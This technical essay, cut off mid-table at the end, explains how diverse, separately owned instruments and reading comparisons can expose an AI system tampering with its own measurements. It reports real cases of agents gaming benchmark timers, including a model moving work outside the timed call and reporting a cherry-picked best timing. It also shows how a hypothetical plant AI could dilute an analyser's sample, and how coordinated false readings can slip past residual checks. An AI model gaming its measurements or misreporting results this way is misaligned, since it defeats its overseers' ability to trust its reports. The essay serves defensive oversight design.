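# Using different instruments with separate owners to expose tampering with a sensor

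## Why one sensor is not enough to check an AI system

People who put an AI system in charge of physical equipment judge it largely by measurements, such as a temperature, a flow, or the mass of a pollutant leaving a chimney. If the system can affect the measuring device as well as the thing measured, a good reading may mean that the plant is running well or that the device is wrong. One defence is to measure the same quantity in several unrelated ways, give each device to a different organisation, and treat disagreement between the readings as a warning. Nuclear inspectors, aircraft designers and environmental regulators used versions of this method long before anyone proposed it for AI.

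Using different instruments with separate owners matters most to researchers who hope to prove AI systems safe, because a proof about a physical plant still depends on somebody's measurements.

### What a safety guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems supply a quantitative safety guarantee instead of the record of tests they mostly supply today. The guarantee has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification, in a form others can check, ideally a formal proof and otherwise a bound on the probability of failure. For a chemical plant, the world model might be a set of equations linking fuel, temperature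 and filter settings to chimney emissions, and the specification might require at least a 99.9% probability that emissions stay below the limit through the next day.

The guarantee is relative to the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and the proof covers a thousand steps, this is about 90%. But the bound ε must hold for the actions the AI actually takes. A system that selects actions for their effect on a score will tend to find cases where the model is wrong, and there ε may be close to 1.

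In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) used the same framework to develop the idea of a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that confines an AI agent to agreed limits. He argued that physical safety requires a specification of what happens in the environment, because one about the AI's inputs and outputs is too weak. By that standard, the specification should be "less than 100 kg/h leaves the chimney" rather than "the analyser reads below 100". But nobody can tell how much leaves the chimney except through a reading from something like the analyser.

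The argument depends on measurements at several points. Engineers fit the world model to past data. Before each decision, the controller needs an estimate of the plant's present state, which has to come from measurements because the laws of physics don't supply it. During operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions so that a backup controller can take over when the model stops fitting. An AI that can push the measured value towards the predicted one defeats both this monitor and the limit check.

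*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes a small example of this problem, with an outside attacker in place of the AI. A mobile robot needs a safety world model's approval for its next movements. The attacker corrupts a camera image, and from that image the model predicts three seconds without obstacles and approves the movements. The approval can be wrong even if the model makes no error in its calculation.

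Better proofs won't close this gap. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general models were acquiring the needed abilities anyway. He also argued that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. That seems right for software, but a proof about a plant also relies on measured facts. Ammann's 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI* concludes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For a plant, one of those assumptions is that the stack analyser reads correctly.

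### Instruments, owners and false readings

An *instrument* here means a sensor together with everything that turns its signal into a reported number: the sampling path, the calibration, the software and the data link. A *reading* is the value the instrument reports, as distinct from the true value of the quantity. The definition of an instrument is broad because tampering can happen outside the sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect interference and erase their own cryptographic keys, after which they can no longer sign data. This protects the sensor itself, but if someone lets clean air into the pipe in front of it, the intact sensor will measure and sign the concentration in the wrong gas.

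*Tampering* is changing a reading without a matching change in the quantity it is meant to measure, whatever the motive. NIST, the US standards institute, takes a similar view of cheating in AI evaluations. It holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

Leaving out motive makes it harder to tell honest faults from tampering, and operators need to tell them apart, if only because the remedies differ. Tampering comes from the party being judged, and in an AI system it may simply be a habit that training rewarded. A fault arises regardless of its effect on the score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes honest faults in the software that grades AI agents. In 68% of 2,334 records from an airline test, the log showed the grader's own reference solution as if the agent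 had carried it out. In another case, regrading old runs with new code changed scores by between −7 and +2.5 points on airline tasks, and by as much as −82 points on telecom tasks. The software didn't crash, and the numbers looked plausible. The scores also moved in both directions, which one would not expect from tampering aimed at a better score. Errors that all favour the operator are more suspicious, though an honest fault such as a slowly clogging filter can do the same.

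*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists sensor malfunction and maliciously induced mismatch as problems that a monitoring system should be able to tell apart. That is hard to do with only one reading and nothing to compare it with.

Maintenance can fit the definition of tampering. When a technician feeds bottled reference gas into an analyser, the reading jumps even though the chimney's output hasn't changed. This is acceptable when the instrument's *owner* announces the work, marks the data from that interval as not counting, and records what changed. The owner is the only party allowed to open, calibrate, repair and update the instrument, and it also signs the instrument's data.

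One more term. A *common-mode influence* is a single cause that shifts several readings together, so that they agree and are wrong.

### Code that altered its own timer

The clearest documented cases of AI systems corrupting the measurements used to judge them come from work on making programs run faster. An AI agent rewrites a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor), and a timer measures its speed to score the result. The timer is the measuring instrument, and it runs on the same machine as the code it tests.

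*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU kernel problems, reports that some agents' code replaced the timing function with its own version, so the score no longer came from the clock. Other submissions left the timer alone but ran the work on a parallel stream that the timer did not cover, or computed the answer once during the correctness check and copied the stored result during the timed runs. During early training of *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system that learns to write kernels by reinforcement learning, 82 of 250 programs used the parallel-stream trick, which inflated the overall speedup to 18-fold. This does not require a plan to cheat, since training rewarded short times and the trick was an easy way to get them.

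Anthropic described a similar episode in April 2026, in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. One test asked the model to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed call and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed call only looked up the result. Anthropic had not seen this trick before in these evaluations. Its evaluation software checks all transcripts for cheating and other problems. Anthropic left the flagged runs out of the final scores, and people reviewed every run that reached the maximum score.

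A second clock, started when the whole program started and stopped when it ended, would have counted the moved work. It would have shown no gain from the move while the official timer showed a large one. *SOL-ExecBench* has something still further from the agent's reach, a number that nobody times at all. Separate software works out, from a reference program that the agent did not write, how many arithmetic operations a task needs and how many bytes it has to move. The shortest possible runtime is then

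T_min = max(operations ÷ computing rate, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth).

For one task this gives a lower bound of 0.06 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.01 milliseconds would be impossible, and the benchmark treats any time below the bound as a reason for an audit. The audit covers the bound as well as the agent's code, because the bound is calculated only from the shapes of the data and so doesn't account for shortcuts that particular values allow. The check also misses false times above the bound, such as a reported 0.07 milliseconds for a kernel that takes 0.5.

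Other benchmark designers have applied separate ownership on a small scale by keeping the measuring instrument out of reach of the code it measures. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in processes that the generated kernel cannot touch, and *CANN Bench* (2026) makes it a principle that the evaluator controls the measurement path.

Another episode in the same system card falls just outside the definition. Asked to optimise some code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. The timer worked and each reading was sound, but selecting the best one was misleading. A second timer would probably have agreed with the first on each run, so the remedy is to have a separate owner report every reading, so that the model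 can't choose among them.

How often agents cheat varies a great deal. *CheatBench* (2026) found overall rates from 11.2% to 77.9% across nine agents. Adding an instruction such as "Don't cheat!" could cut the rate substantially but did not reliably stop the behaviour. Cheating in that benchmark covers much more than corrupted measurements, so these figures are no estimate of how often a plant controller would interfere with a sensor. They are a good reason not to rely on telling it not to. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that agents which rewrite their own supporting software can carry a corrupted check forward into every later round. (Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, had built a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering in 2023.)

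These cases all involve software, where the code being judged runs on the same machine as the clock that times it. In an industrial plant, an AI system has fewer ways to reach the instrument, but it still has some.

### A hypothetical plant with three instruments

In a hypothetical plant, an AI system sets the fuel mix, temperatures and valves. The plant's permit allows it to emit up to 100 kg of a pollutant per hour. Three instruments measure the emissions.

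| Instrument | How it arrives at kg/h | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| A, an analyser in the stack | Concentration in gas drawn from the stack, multiplied by the gas flow | The operator's contractor |
| B, a mass balance from feed meters | Pollutant-forming material entering with the feed, minus what the plant retains | The regulator |
| C, an optical sensor aimed at the plume | Light that the pollutant absorbs across the plume, combined with the wind speed | A university |

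Suppose the plant is really emitting 140 kg/h: 200,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, with 700 milligrams of pollutant in each. The AI controls an air valve that keeps A's sampling probe clean. It opens the valve while the probe is drawing gas, and one part of clean air mixes with every two parts of stack gas. The analyser now measures 467 milligrams per cubic metre and A reports 93 kg/h. The AI need not know what the analyser is for. It is enough that opening the valve went along with better scores. (By the definition above the valve is part of instrument A, and the contractor should have held it.)

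If A is the only instrument, the plant passes. B works from the feed and C from the plume, so both should still give a figure near 140, and somebody has to explain why A reads 93.

The design requires different methods, different owners, and a comparison of the readings. Two more analysers on the same sampling pipe would not have helped here, since the clean air would have diluted all three samples alike. An example from number theory illustrates the need for different methods. It comes from *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC uses it for another question, whether one can recognise sensor tampering from the inner workings of a predictive model. Fermat's test for whether n is prime picks a random number a and checks that aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a on division by n. Primes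 always pass, but a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. Repeating the test with a new a is therefore like adding another sensor of the same kind, and a search optimised to find numbers that pass can end up at a Carmichael number. A test that works differently, such as Rabin–Miller, can show that the number is composite.

Giving the instruments different owners guards against tampering through access rights. If the contractor held all three instruments, one stolen password or bad software update could affect every reading, even if the instruments relied on different physics. The regulator's control of B should be checked for the same reason, because the feed meters are inside the plant.

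The two requirements together give redundancy its value. Dalrymple and colleagues recall the standard calculation that if two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and they fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². If each fails one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million. But if a tenth of each instrument's failures come from a shared cause that makes both fail, the joint rate rises to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. These figures assume accidental failures. An AI under pressure to produce good readings does not cause failures at random, and it gains the most from a cause that moves all three readings at once.

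Three accurate files in three offices can expose tampering only once someone compares them. ARC considers large numbers of redundant sensors as a defence against tampering, but one of its two main worries is that a reading may just be whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre. In that case, anyone who can rewrite the dataset can make A, B and C agree. The comparator, the person or program that receives all the readings and decides whether they disagree, must therefore receive signed readings directly from each owner, over links that the plant's AI cannot write to.

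## How comparing readings exposes a false one

Two instruments almost never give exactly the same reading, even when nobody has tampered with either. The comparator at the plant therefore needs a rule for how large a difference must be before someone investigates.

### Comparing the three readings

The comparator can subtract readings only if they cover the same period. Feed that passes B's meters becomes gas in the stack some minutes later, and the optical sensor C detects that gas only after it has left the chimney. Suppose emissions rise steadily by 40 kg/h over an hour and B's record runs 15 minutes ahead of A's. B will then read 10 kg/h above A even though both work perfectly. So the comparator shifts each record by its known delay and compares averages over the same hour. The owner's signature must cover the time as well as the value; otherwise someone could resend last week's clean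 readings as today's.

Each reading also needs an uncertainty, U, which is a margin wide enough that a working instrument lands within U of the true value about 95% of the time. Say that U is 4 kg/h for A, 8 for B and 12 for C. Calibration laboratories, which check one another by measuring the same object, divide the difference between two results by the uncertainty of that difference:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

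The uncertainties add as squares because unrelated errors sometimes cancel. An E above 1 counts as a disagreement, and the comparator raises an alarm.

In one particular hour A reads 95 kg/h, B reads 118 and C reads 124.

| Pair | Difference (kg/h) | Combined uncertainty (kg/h) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 23 | 8.9 | 2.57 |
| A–C | 29 | 12.6 | 2.29 |
| B–C | 6 | 14.4 | 0.42 |

B and C agree with each other but not with A, so A is the one to inspect. This assumes that only one instrument is false. The three readings would be the same if A were accurate and B and C both read more than 20 kg/h too high.

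Averaging the readings before comparing them would have hidden most of this. The standard weighted average gives each reading a weight of 1/U², so the instrument with the smallest stated uncertainty, here A, counts most. The average of all three is about 102 kg/h, barely over the permit's limit of 100, while B and C alone average about 120.

The alarm also depends on the stated uncertainties. If the contractor who owns A declared an uncertainty of 30 for that hour, A's scores against B and C would drop to 0.74 and 0.90, and no alarm would follow. The parties should agree on each U in advance, from calibration records, and no owner should be able to increase it alone. The formula also requires the errors to be unrelated. If the owners of A and C calibrate with the same faulty reference gas, the common error cancels in the subtraction and E doesn't show it.

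### False alarms and hidden errors

Suppose the plant emits 108 kg/h and B reads exactly that. A can report 99.1, because a difference of 8.9 gives an E just under 1. C doesn't expose the false reading either, because its uncertainty is larger than B's. The plant is 8% over its limit, but the official instrument shows it under the limit and no pair of instruments disagrees.

Whether a comparison with B exposes tampering with A depends partly on chance, because B's error changes from hour to hour. If U is two standard deviations of a normally distributed error, the difference between A and B without tampering has a standard deviation of about 4.5 kg/h. A false reading that is 8.9 kg/h too low then sets off the A–B alarm about half the time. A has to read about 16 kg/h too low for a single comparison to catch it 95% of the time.

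Lowering the threshold would catch smaller errors but add to the false alarms, which are already too frequent. Even when no one has tampered with the instruments, about 4.6% of comparisons exceed a threshold of 1 by chance. The plant compares readings every hour, so the A–B pair alone would produce around 400 false alarms a year, and people would soon stop responding to them. Raising the threshold to 1.5 cuts this to about 24 a year, but A can then differ from B by up to 13.4 kg/h without an alarm. A more precise instrument would catch smaller errors without adding false alarms. If the regulator halves B's uncertainty to 4 kg/h, the largest difference that passes at a threshold of 1 falls from 8.9 to 5.7 kg/h.

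Comparing averages over a longer period can also expose a false reading. If A reads 8.9 below B every hour for a day, each hourly comparison passes, but the daily averages still differ by 8.9. If the honest errors are independent from one hour to the next, averaging reduces the uncertainty of that difference by a factor of √24, which makes E about 4.9, so the daily comparison fails. But part of any real uncertainty, such as a calibration error, stays the same from hour to hour, and averaging doesn't reduce it. An AI system that tampers only during the few hours when emissions exceed the limit also changes the daily average less.

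*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) analyses this comparison over a long run of readings. Its simplest example has three sensors measuring one slowly changing quantity, with an adversary controlling one of them. Without noise, the two good sensors give the same output, so a majority vote identifies the correct reading. With noise, the comparator tries each pair in turn. It computes an estimate from that pair alone using a Kalman filter, a running estimate that weighs each new reading against a prediction. It then checks over a long window whether the pair's outputs scatter around the estimate as much as noise alone would cause. A pair that passes is good enough to use, even if one of its sensors is slightly false.

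"Good enough" here means that, over a long enough window and with high probability, the estimate is about as accurate as one from the least informative set of sensors that the adversary might have left intact. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary could set its sensors' outputs to zero so that they contribute nothing. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can't foresee future noise and that it controls the same sensors throughout. The second assumption seems less likely to hold for an AI system that has months to try things.

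### Missing readings and a corrupted comparator

Fog can stop C from working, and so can a cloth over the lens. Either way the comparator should record that hour as only partly checked. With C gone, A and B can still show that one of them is false, but they can't show which. The comparator shouldn't fill the gap with C's last value, and still less with a prediction from the plant's own model, because this would compare A with the number the AI system expects to see. Gaps that keep coinciding with high emissions deserve an alarm of their own. (An owner who withholds data until the operator has declared its own figure is doing something different, since those data do arrive.)

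A corrupted comparator is worse than a corrupted instrument, because a program that always prints "agreement" makes every instrument useless for detecting tampering. Each of the three owners should therefore send its signed readings to the others and run the comparison on its own computer. The computers do the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so their results should match to the last digit, and any mismatch means that a comparator or a data link has gone wrong. One uncorrupted comparator is enough to raise the alarm, and anyone who doubts the alarm can redo the calculation from the signed readings. If an owner sends 95 to one comparator and 115 to another for the same hour, the two signatures prove that it sent conflicting readings. The plant should also treat a missing comparator report as an alarm, because otherwise an attacker could block the warning by cutting a cable.

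There is less research on this part of the system than on false sensors. Mishra and colleagues mention earlier work that uses coding techniques to spread the estimation over several observers, so that the result stays correct even if an observer is corrupt. That work assumes that none of the sensors are corrupt.

### How many instruments it takes

The number of instruments a plant needs depends on whether its operators want to detect that a reading is false or identify which one is. Ignoring noise for now, we assume that every untampered instrument reads the true value x exactly. There are n instruments, each measuring the quantity directly, and an adversary can set k of the readings to any values.

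The adversary escapes detection only if all n readings agree on some false value. A single honest instrument prevents that, because it reads the true value x regardless of the others. So k + 1 instruments are enough to detect k false readings. With only k instruments, the adversary controls them all and can escape detection.

Identifying which readings are false takes more instruments. If the adversary controls k of 2k instruments, it can make all k read the same false value y. The other half read the true value x, and a reader can't tell from the readings which half is right. With one more honest instrument, at least k + 1 of the 2k + 1 readings equal x and at most k equal any other value, so the value shared by at least k + 1 readings is the true one.

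| Instruments | Most false readings they can detect | Most they can identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Three instruments can detect two false readings or identify one, but they can't do both. They can detect two only if the comparator raises an alarm without taking a vote. In a vote, two instruments that are wrong together will outvote the good one, as happened on an aircraft whose voting logic rejected the correct sensor. With four instruments, one false reading is outvoted three to one, and two matching false readings produce a tie that a person has to look into. In general, identifying up to t false readings while still detecting up to s of them (with s at least t) takes t + s + 1 instruments. Each missing reading reduces the number of instruments by one, so a three-instrument plant that loses instrument C to fog every winter has only two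 during that time.

Error-correcting codes follow the same arithmetic, a connection that Mishra and colleagues work out. Measuring one quantity n times is like sending the same symbol n times, so any two valid messages differ in all n places. A code whose messages differ in at least d places can detect up to d − 1 errors and correct any number below d/2.

The k in these formulas should count whatever an adversary can take over at once. If one stolen password opens all of an owner's instruments, k has to count owners. Suppose the plant has five instruments, of which the contractor holds three and two other parties hold one each. Whoever corrupts the contractor controls three of the five and wins every vote, even though by the table five instruments are enough to identify two false readings. The proofs still hold if "instrument" is replaced with "owner", so the plant needs k + 1 owners to detect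 k corrupt ones and 2k + 1 to identify them. The simplest way to apply this is to combine each owner's readings into one before comparing. A second instrument with the same owner still reduces noise and exposes accidental faults, but it doesn't add a vote.

### When the instruments measure different things

Few plants can afford five instruments on one quantity. Most have a thermometer in one place and a flow meter in another, and rely on a model of how the quantities are related. Comparing readings still works, but the number of instruments needed to expose a false one has to be counted differently.

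Let the vector x(t) describe the condition of the plant at time t. In the simplest case the plant changes from one moment to the next by a fixed rule, and the instruments respond to its condition by another:

x(t + 1) = F x(t)

y(t) = H x(t) + a(t)

Here F describes how the plant evolves, H x(t) is what working instruments would read, and a(t) holds the false amounts, which are zero for every untampered instrument. (We can move the effect of known control actions to the left-hand side, so the argument can ignore it.) Engineers call such a system *observable* if the readings over some period determine its state. One thermometer may be enough even if the state includes several temperatures, because heat from elsewhere eventually reaches the thermometer.

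Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *s-sparse observable* if removing any s sensors leaves it observable. They prove that one can recover the state despite k corrupted sensors exactly when the system is 2k-sparse observable.

The proof is short. Put the readings from the whole period into one long vector Y = Ox + e, where O gives what the sensors would read over time from a starting state x, and e is the false part. Suppose that two different states x and x′ both explain Y, with false parts e and e′ that each involve at most k sensors. Then

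O(x − x′) = e′ − e.

The right-hand side is zero except at the sensors that are false under at least one of the two explanations, and there are at most 2k of these. All the other sensors would therefore give identical readings in the states x and x′. They could not determine the state without the removed sensors, which contradicts the assumption that the system is 2k-sparse observable.

The converse also holds, and its proof shows an adversary how to attack. If a set of 2k sensors is removed, the remaining sensors may be unable to distinguish two states. In that case, the adversary can arrange for half of the 2k sensors to read as they would in the first state and the other half as they would in the second. Either state is then consistent with all the readings, with only k sensors false.

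Detecting corrupted sensors takes half as much redundancy as recovering the state despite them. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018), which uses a different name for k-sparse observability, proves that this property is enough to detect k corrupted sensors. In the special case where every sensor measures the same quantity directly, any one remaining sensor determines the state, so detection again takes k + 1 sensors and recovery takes 2k + 1. Shoukry and Tabuada also note that no method can reliably recover the state once half or more of the sensors are corrupt.

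Five sensors on a changing system can expose far fewer false readings than five direct measurements. Lee and colleagues give the example of three rotating masses joined in a row by springs. Three sensors each measure the angle of one mass, and two more measure the difference in angle between neighbours. By the table above, five instruments should detect four false readings and identify two, but these five can detect only two and identify one. If an adversary adds the same constant to all three angle readings, the two difference sensors still agree with them, because turning the whole assembly doesn't change the differences. In a simulation, they feed a false signal into the first angle sensor after two seconds. Their estimator still follows the true motion, and the controller keeps the third mass on target.

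For the chimney, an instrument is useful as a check only if its reading would change with the answer. A fuel meter reads the same whether or not the exhaust filter works, so even a well-made and honestly run meter can't reveal a failed filter. A designer who counts it as a check on the filter will think the plant is safer than it is. Mishra and colleagues give an abstract example in which one of five sensors reads the same in two different states and the other four split two against two, so both states explain the readings equally well.

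Noise adds a hidden error here as well, and Lee and colleagues calculate a limit on its size. If honest errors never exceed v, and the residuals (the gaps between the readings and the best-fitting state) stay below their alarm threshold, no false amount can exceed a constant times v. For three identical instruments that measure one quantity directly, of which one may be corrupt, their formula gives a constant of about 5.5. This limit covers the worst case, so the real hidden error will often be smaller.

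Real plants are also rarely linear. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to a class of nonlinear systems. If no alarm is raised, either there is no attack or the attack is too small to distinguish from noise and disturbances. The threshold varies with time to allow for errors in the estimates before they settle. This matters for a plant that starts and stops, because a fixed threshold will either raise an alarm at every start-up or be too high for the rest of the day.

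Finding the false sensors means searching through combinations of sensors, which can take a lot of computation. The search is quick with three or five instruments on a chimney. For larger systems, Lee and colleagues reduce the computation by searching only when the number of sensors that don't fit the current estimate exceeds the number assumed to be corrupt.

### False readings that fit the model

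Someone who knows the model used to check the readings can choose errors that fit it, as Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 for electricity grids. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from many meters, and they had long looked for bad data by checking how well the readings fit the estimate.

The check works as follows. The operator has readings y = Hx plus noise, and computes the state x̂ that fits them best. The residual is r = y − Hx̂, and a large residual means that some reading is bad. Now let an attacker pick any vector c and add a = Hc to the readings. The best-fitting state moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

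y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂ = r.

The residual is exactly the same as before the tampering, so the check gives the same result however wrong the estimate is. Liu, Ning and Reiter called this kind of tampering *false data injection*.

Comparing readings can miss tampering when an attacker changes more than one of them. For example, in a main gas duct that splits into two branches, the main meter reads 100 and the branch meters read 60 and 40. The check is that the branch readings add up to the main reading. An attacker who wants to hide some of the flow in the first branch changes its reading to 50 and the main reading to 90. The check still passes, because 50 + 40 = 90. The second branch's meter is accurate, and its owner can truthfully vouch for it, but its reading doesn't help expose the tampering.

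With m instruments and n unknown quantities, corrupting m − n + 1 instruments is always enough for this. The attacker needs a nonzero c that leaves the n − 1 honest readings unchanged, and one always exists because n − 1 equations in n unknowns have a nonzero solution. In the duct example, m is 3 and n is 2, so two corrupted meters are enough. If all the instruments measure a single quantity, n is 1, and the attacker has to corrupt every one of them. This is a strong reason to measure the quantity in the permit directly with several instruments, even in a plant with a good model and plenty of other meters. Where this isn't possible, the instruments that are hardest to reach should be enough to determine the state on their own. Any false state would then conflict with at least one reading that the attacker can't alter.

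This kind of attack takes coordination. A mistake in the attacker's copy of the model H leaves a residual, though noise can mask a small one. An outside attacker has to steal or reconstruct the model first. An AI system that controls the plant probably has the model already, because it needs one to do its job. If training rewards good readings and penalises alarms, the system might also find errors that fit the model without looking for them, because those errors bring the reward without the penalty.

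### When every reading is false

If an adversary controls every relevant instrument, they can report readings that an honest, well-run plant could have produced, and no calculation on those readings can expose the tampering. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, possibly from the AI system itself. A model that predicts the readings well may have to represent internally whether emissions really fell or somebody interfered with the instruments.

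*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes detecting tampering by examining why a model predicts good sensor readings. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what a model has worked out but doesn't report.) The method starts with cases in which nobody has tampered with the sensors and looks for the normal reason the model predicts good readings. It then tests whether that reason still applies in a new case. If the model again predicts good readings but for a different reason, tampering is a likely explanation. ARC presents this as a hope, and the outline leaves out much of the difficulty.

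Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research tested simpler methods with the same aim in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four datasets of texts. Each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which the detector doesn't see in training. When every measurement is positive, the example is a *real positive* if the true answer is yes and a *fake positive* if it is no. A language model learns to predict the measurements from the text, and the task is to turn this model into a detector that separates the real positives from the fake ones.

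One of the datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and other lines of code overwrite the shine and description measurements. Each measurement is defeated by a separate trick, and the chimney's designers would have to worry about the same kind of tampering.

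The detectors also get a *trusted set* of simpler examples in which all the measurements are known to be correct. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Roger and colleagues compare each method with simple baselines and with an upper limit set by detectors that do train on the true answers.

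| Dataset | What the measurements check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties of the vault's contents | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Three audits of whether a fictional AI made its target profit | Three methods beat the baselines, well below the ceiling |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Two methods beat the baselines, below the ceiling |
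| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its test cases | No method beats the baselines |

Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four methods nearly reach the ceiling on the diamond dataset, and in another that they fall well short of it. Across the datasets, the results rank in roughly the same order as the models' ability to predict individual measurements. On the same kind of 0.5-to-1 scale, the models scored 0.97 for the diamonds, 0.92 for the stories, 0.84 for the text properties and 0.77 for the programs. A model that can't predict the measurements presumably hasn't learned much about what produces them.

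The method that did best on the stories and the text properties directly uses disagreement between measurements. Roger and colleagues took the examples in which some measurements were positive and others negative, reasoning that something like tampering must have happened there. They trained a small classifier on the language model's internal activity to tell these examples from the trusted ones, then applied it to examples in which all the measurements agreed. The method works to the extent that successful tampering resembles failed tampering in the model's internal activity. This may be why it did less well on the text properties and failed on the programs, since neither dataset contains failed attempts that leave strong evidence behind.

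A plant with separately owned instruments would collect possible examples of failed tampering as it runs, one for every hour when instrument A disagreed with B and C. The owners should keep these records even after somebody has fixed A. But the plant would also need a model that predicts the readings from the AI system's planned actions, and a period when people understood those actions well enough to be sure that nobody was tampering.

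Tampering is easier to detect in the benchmark than it would be in a real plant. The researchers generated the examples of tampering themselves, and the datasets are fixed, so the tampering was not adapted to get past the detector. Roger and colleagues suggest that later tests should use AI agents with an incentive to avoid actions the detector is likely to flag.

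## Specifying how the measurement methods must differ

The formulas k + 1 and 2k + 1 assume that an adversary has to corrupt each instrument separately. A permit that only asks for "diverse" instruments doesn't guarantee this, since two analysers sold under different brands but built on the same circuit board might well satisfy it. An inspector needs a list of differences to check and a rule for what happens when one is missing. Nuclear regulators have the most developed versions of both.

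### Six kinds of difference

A reactor's protection system reads sensors and shuts the reactor down when the readings are dangerous. Designers often build it as four parallel copies, so that one broken part doesn't disable it. The copies don't help against a programming error, because all four contain it. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) explains how to find where such an error would leave the reactor unprotected. The report, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and usually called NUREG/CR-6303, distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each by how much they help.

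| Kind | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of the components |
| Equipment | Different makers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and adding boron | Different response times |
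| Human | Different companies | Different testers, installers or certifiers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

The ranking rests on engineering judgement. It places two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers, because different makers may buy the same chips, and in extreme cases two suppliers put their own labels on the same circuit boards. Some differences add almost no diversity. For example, engineers used to count a relay that trips the reactor on losing power as diverse from one that trips it on gaining power, but in software a single extra instruction turns one into the other.

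For sensors, signal diversity matters most. Pressure and neutron flux make a strong pair because their sensors respond to different physical effects. Pressure and water level are a weaker pair if the same type of sensor measures both, because whatever upsets that type can falsify both readings. Preckshot also considers accidents that change how a sensor responds in ways nobody can predict, for which the remedy is to measure a different quantity as well. The same reasoning applies to tampering that no designer has thought of.

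Diversity doesn't replace independence. Preckshot assumes that two devices will fail together if they depend on each other or on something they share, however different they are otherwise.

### Blocks that fail together

To apply the list, an analyst first divides the system into *blocks*. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, cannot credibly affect other equipment. A computer or a local network is usually one block. Several circuit boards that share a backplane and a power supply are also one block. Two programs on the same computer normally are too, because their separation depends on the operating system working correctly.

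The analyst then decides which blocks are so similar that one cause might well affect them all. For each such group, the analyst must assume that all the blocks fail at once, that every output takes its most harmful credible value, and that everything else works. The analyst may not multiply the blocks' separate failure probabilities. The analyst works out what the reactor would do, then moves on to the next group. The method doesn't require anyone to guess how the failure would happen or how likely it is, so it is well suited to an AI system, which may find a way to cause the failure that its designers missed.

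At the chimney, false readings do the most harm when they agree. Suppose A and C send their signals through the same model of data logger, both loggers fail in the same hour, and A and C report 93 kg/h while the plant emits 140. B still reads about 140, so the comparator raises an alarm, but a majority vote would reject B. If B used the same model of logger and it failed too, no correct reading would be left.

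The formulas k + 1 and 2k + 1 still apply if k is the number of instruments that use blocks from the same group of similar blocks. With three instruments, identification therefore requires that no two share a block or use similar ones.

### How much difference is enough

Preckshot asks for a documented argument that the chosen differences are enough, but sets no threshold. Plant owners found this hard to use. According to the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010), owners who did the analysis typically concluded that human diversity was the only kind they could claim without much regulatory uncertainty.

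The researchers behind the 2010 document, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, looked at nine nuclear plants outside the United States and at four other industries. They split equipment diversity into two kinds, one for the manufacturer and one for the hardware that processes the logic. They also renamed human diversity "life-cycle" and software diversity "logic", which gave seven kinds with 25 criteria between them. Finally, they combined the criteria into three strategies, each of which starts from a choice of technology. (The letters of the strategies have nothing to do with instruments A, B and C.)

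| Strategy | What the two systems might use | Differences that designers add on purpose | Differences that come with the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
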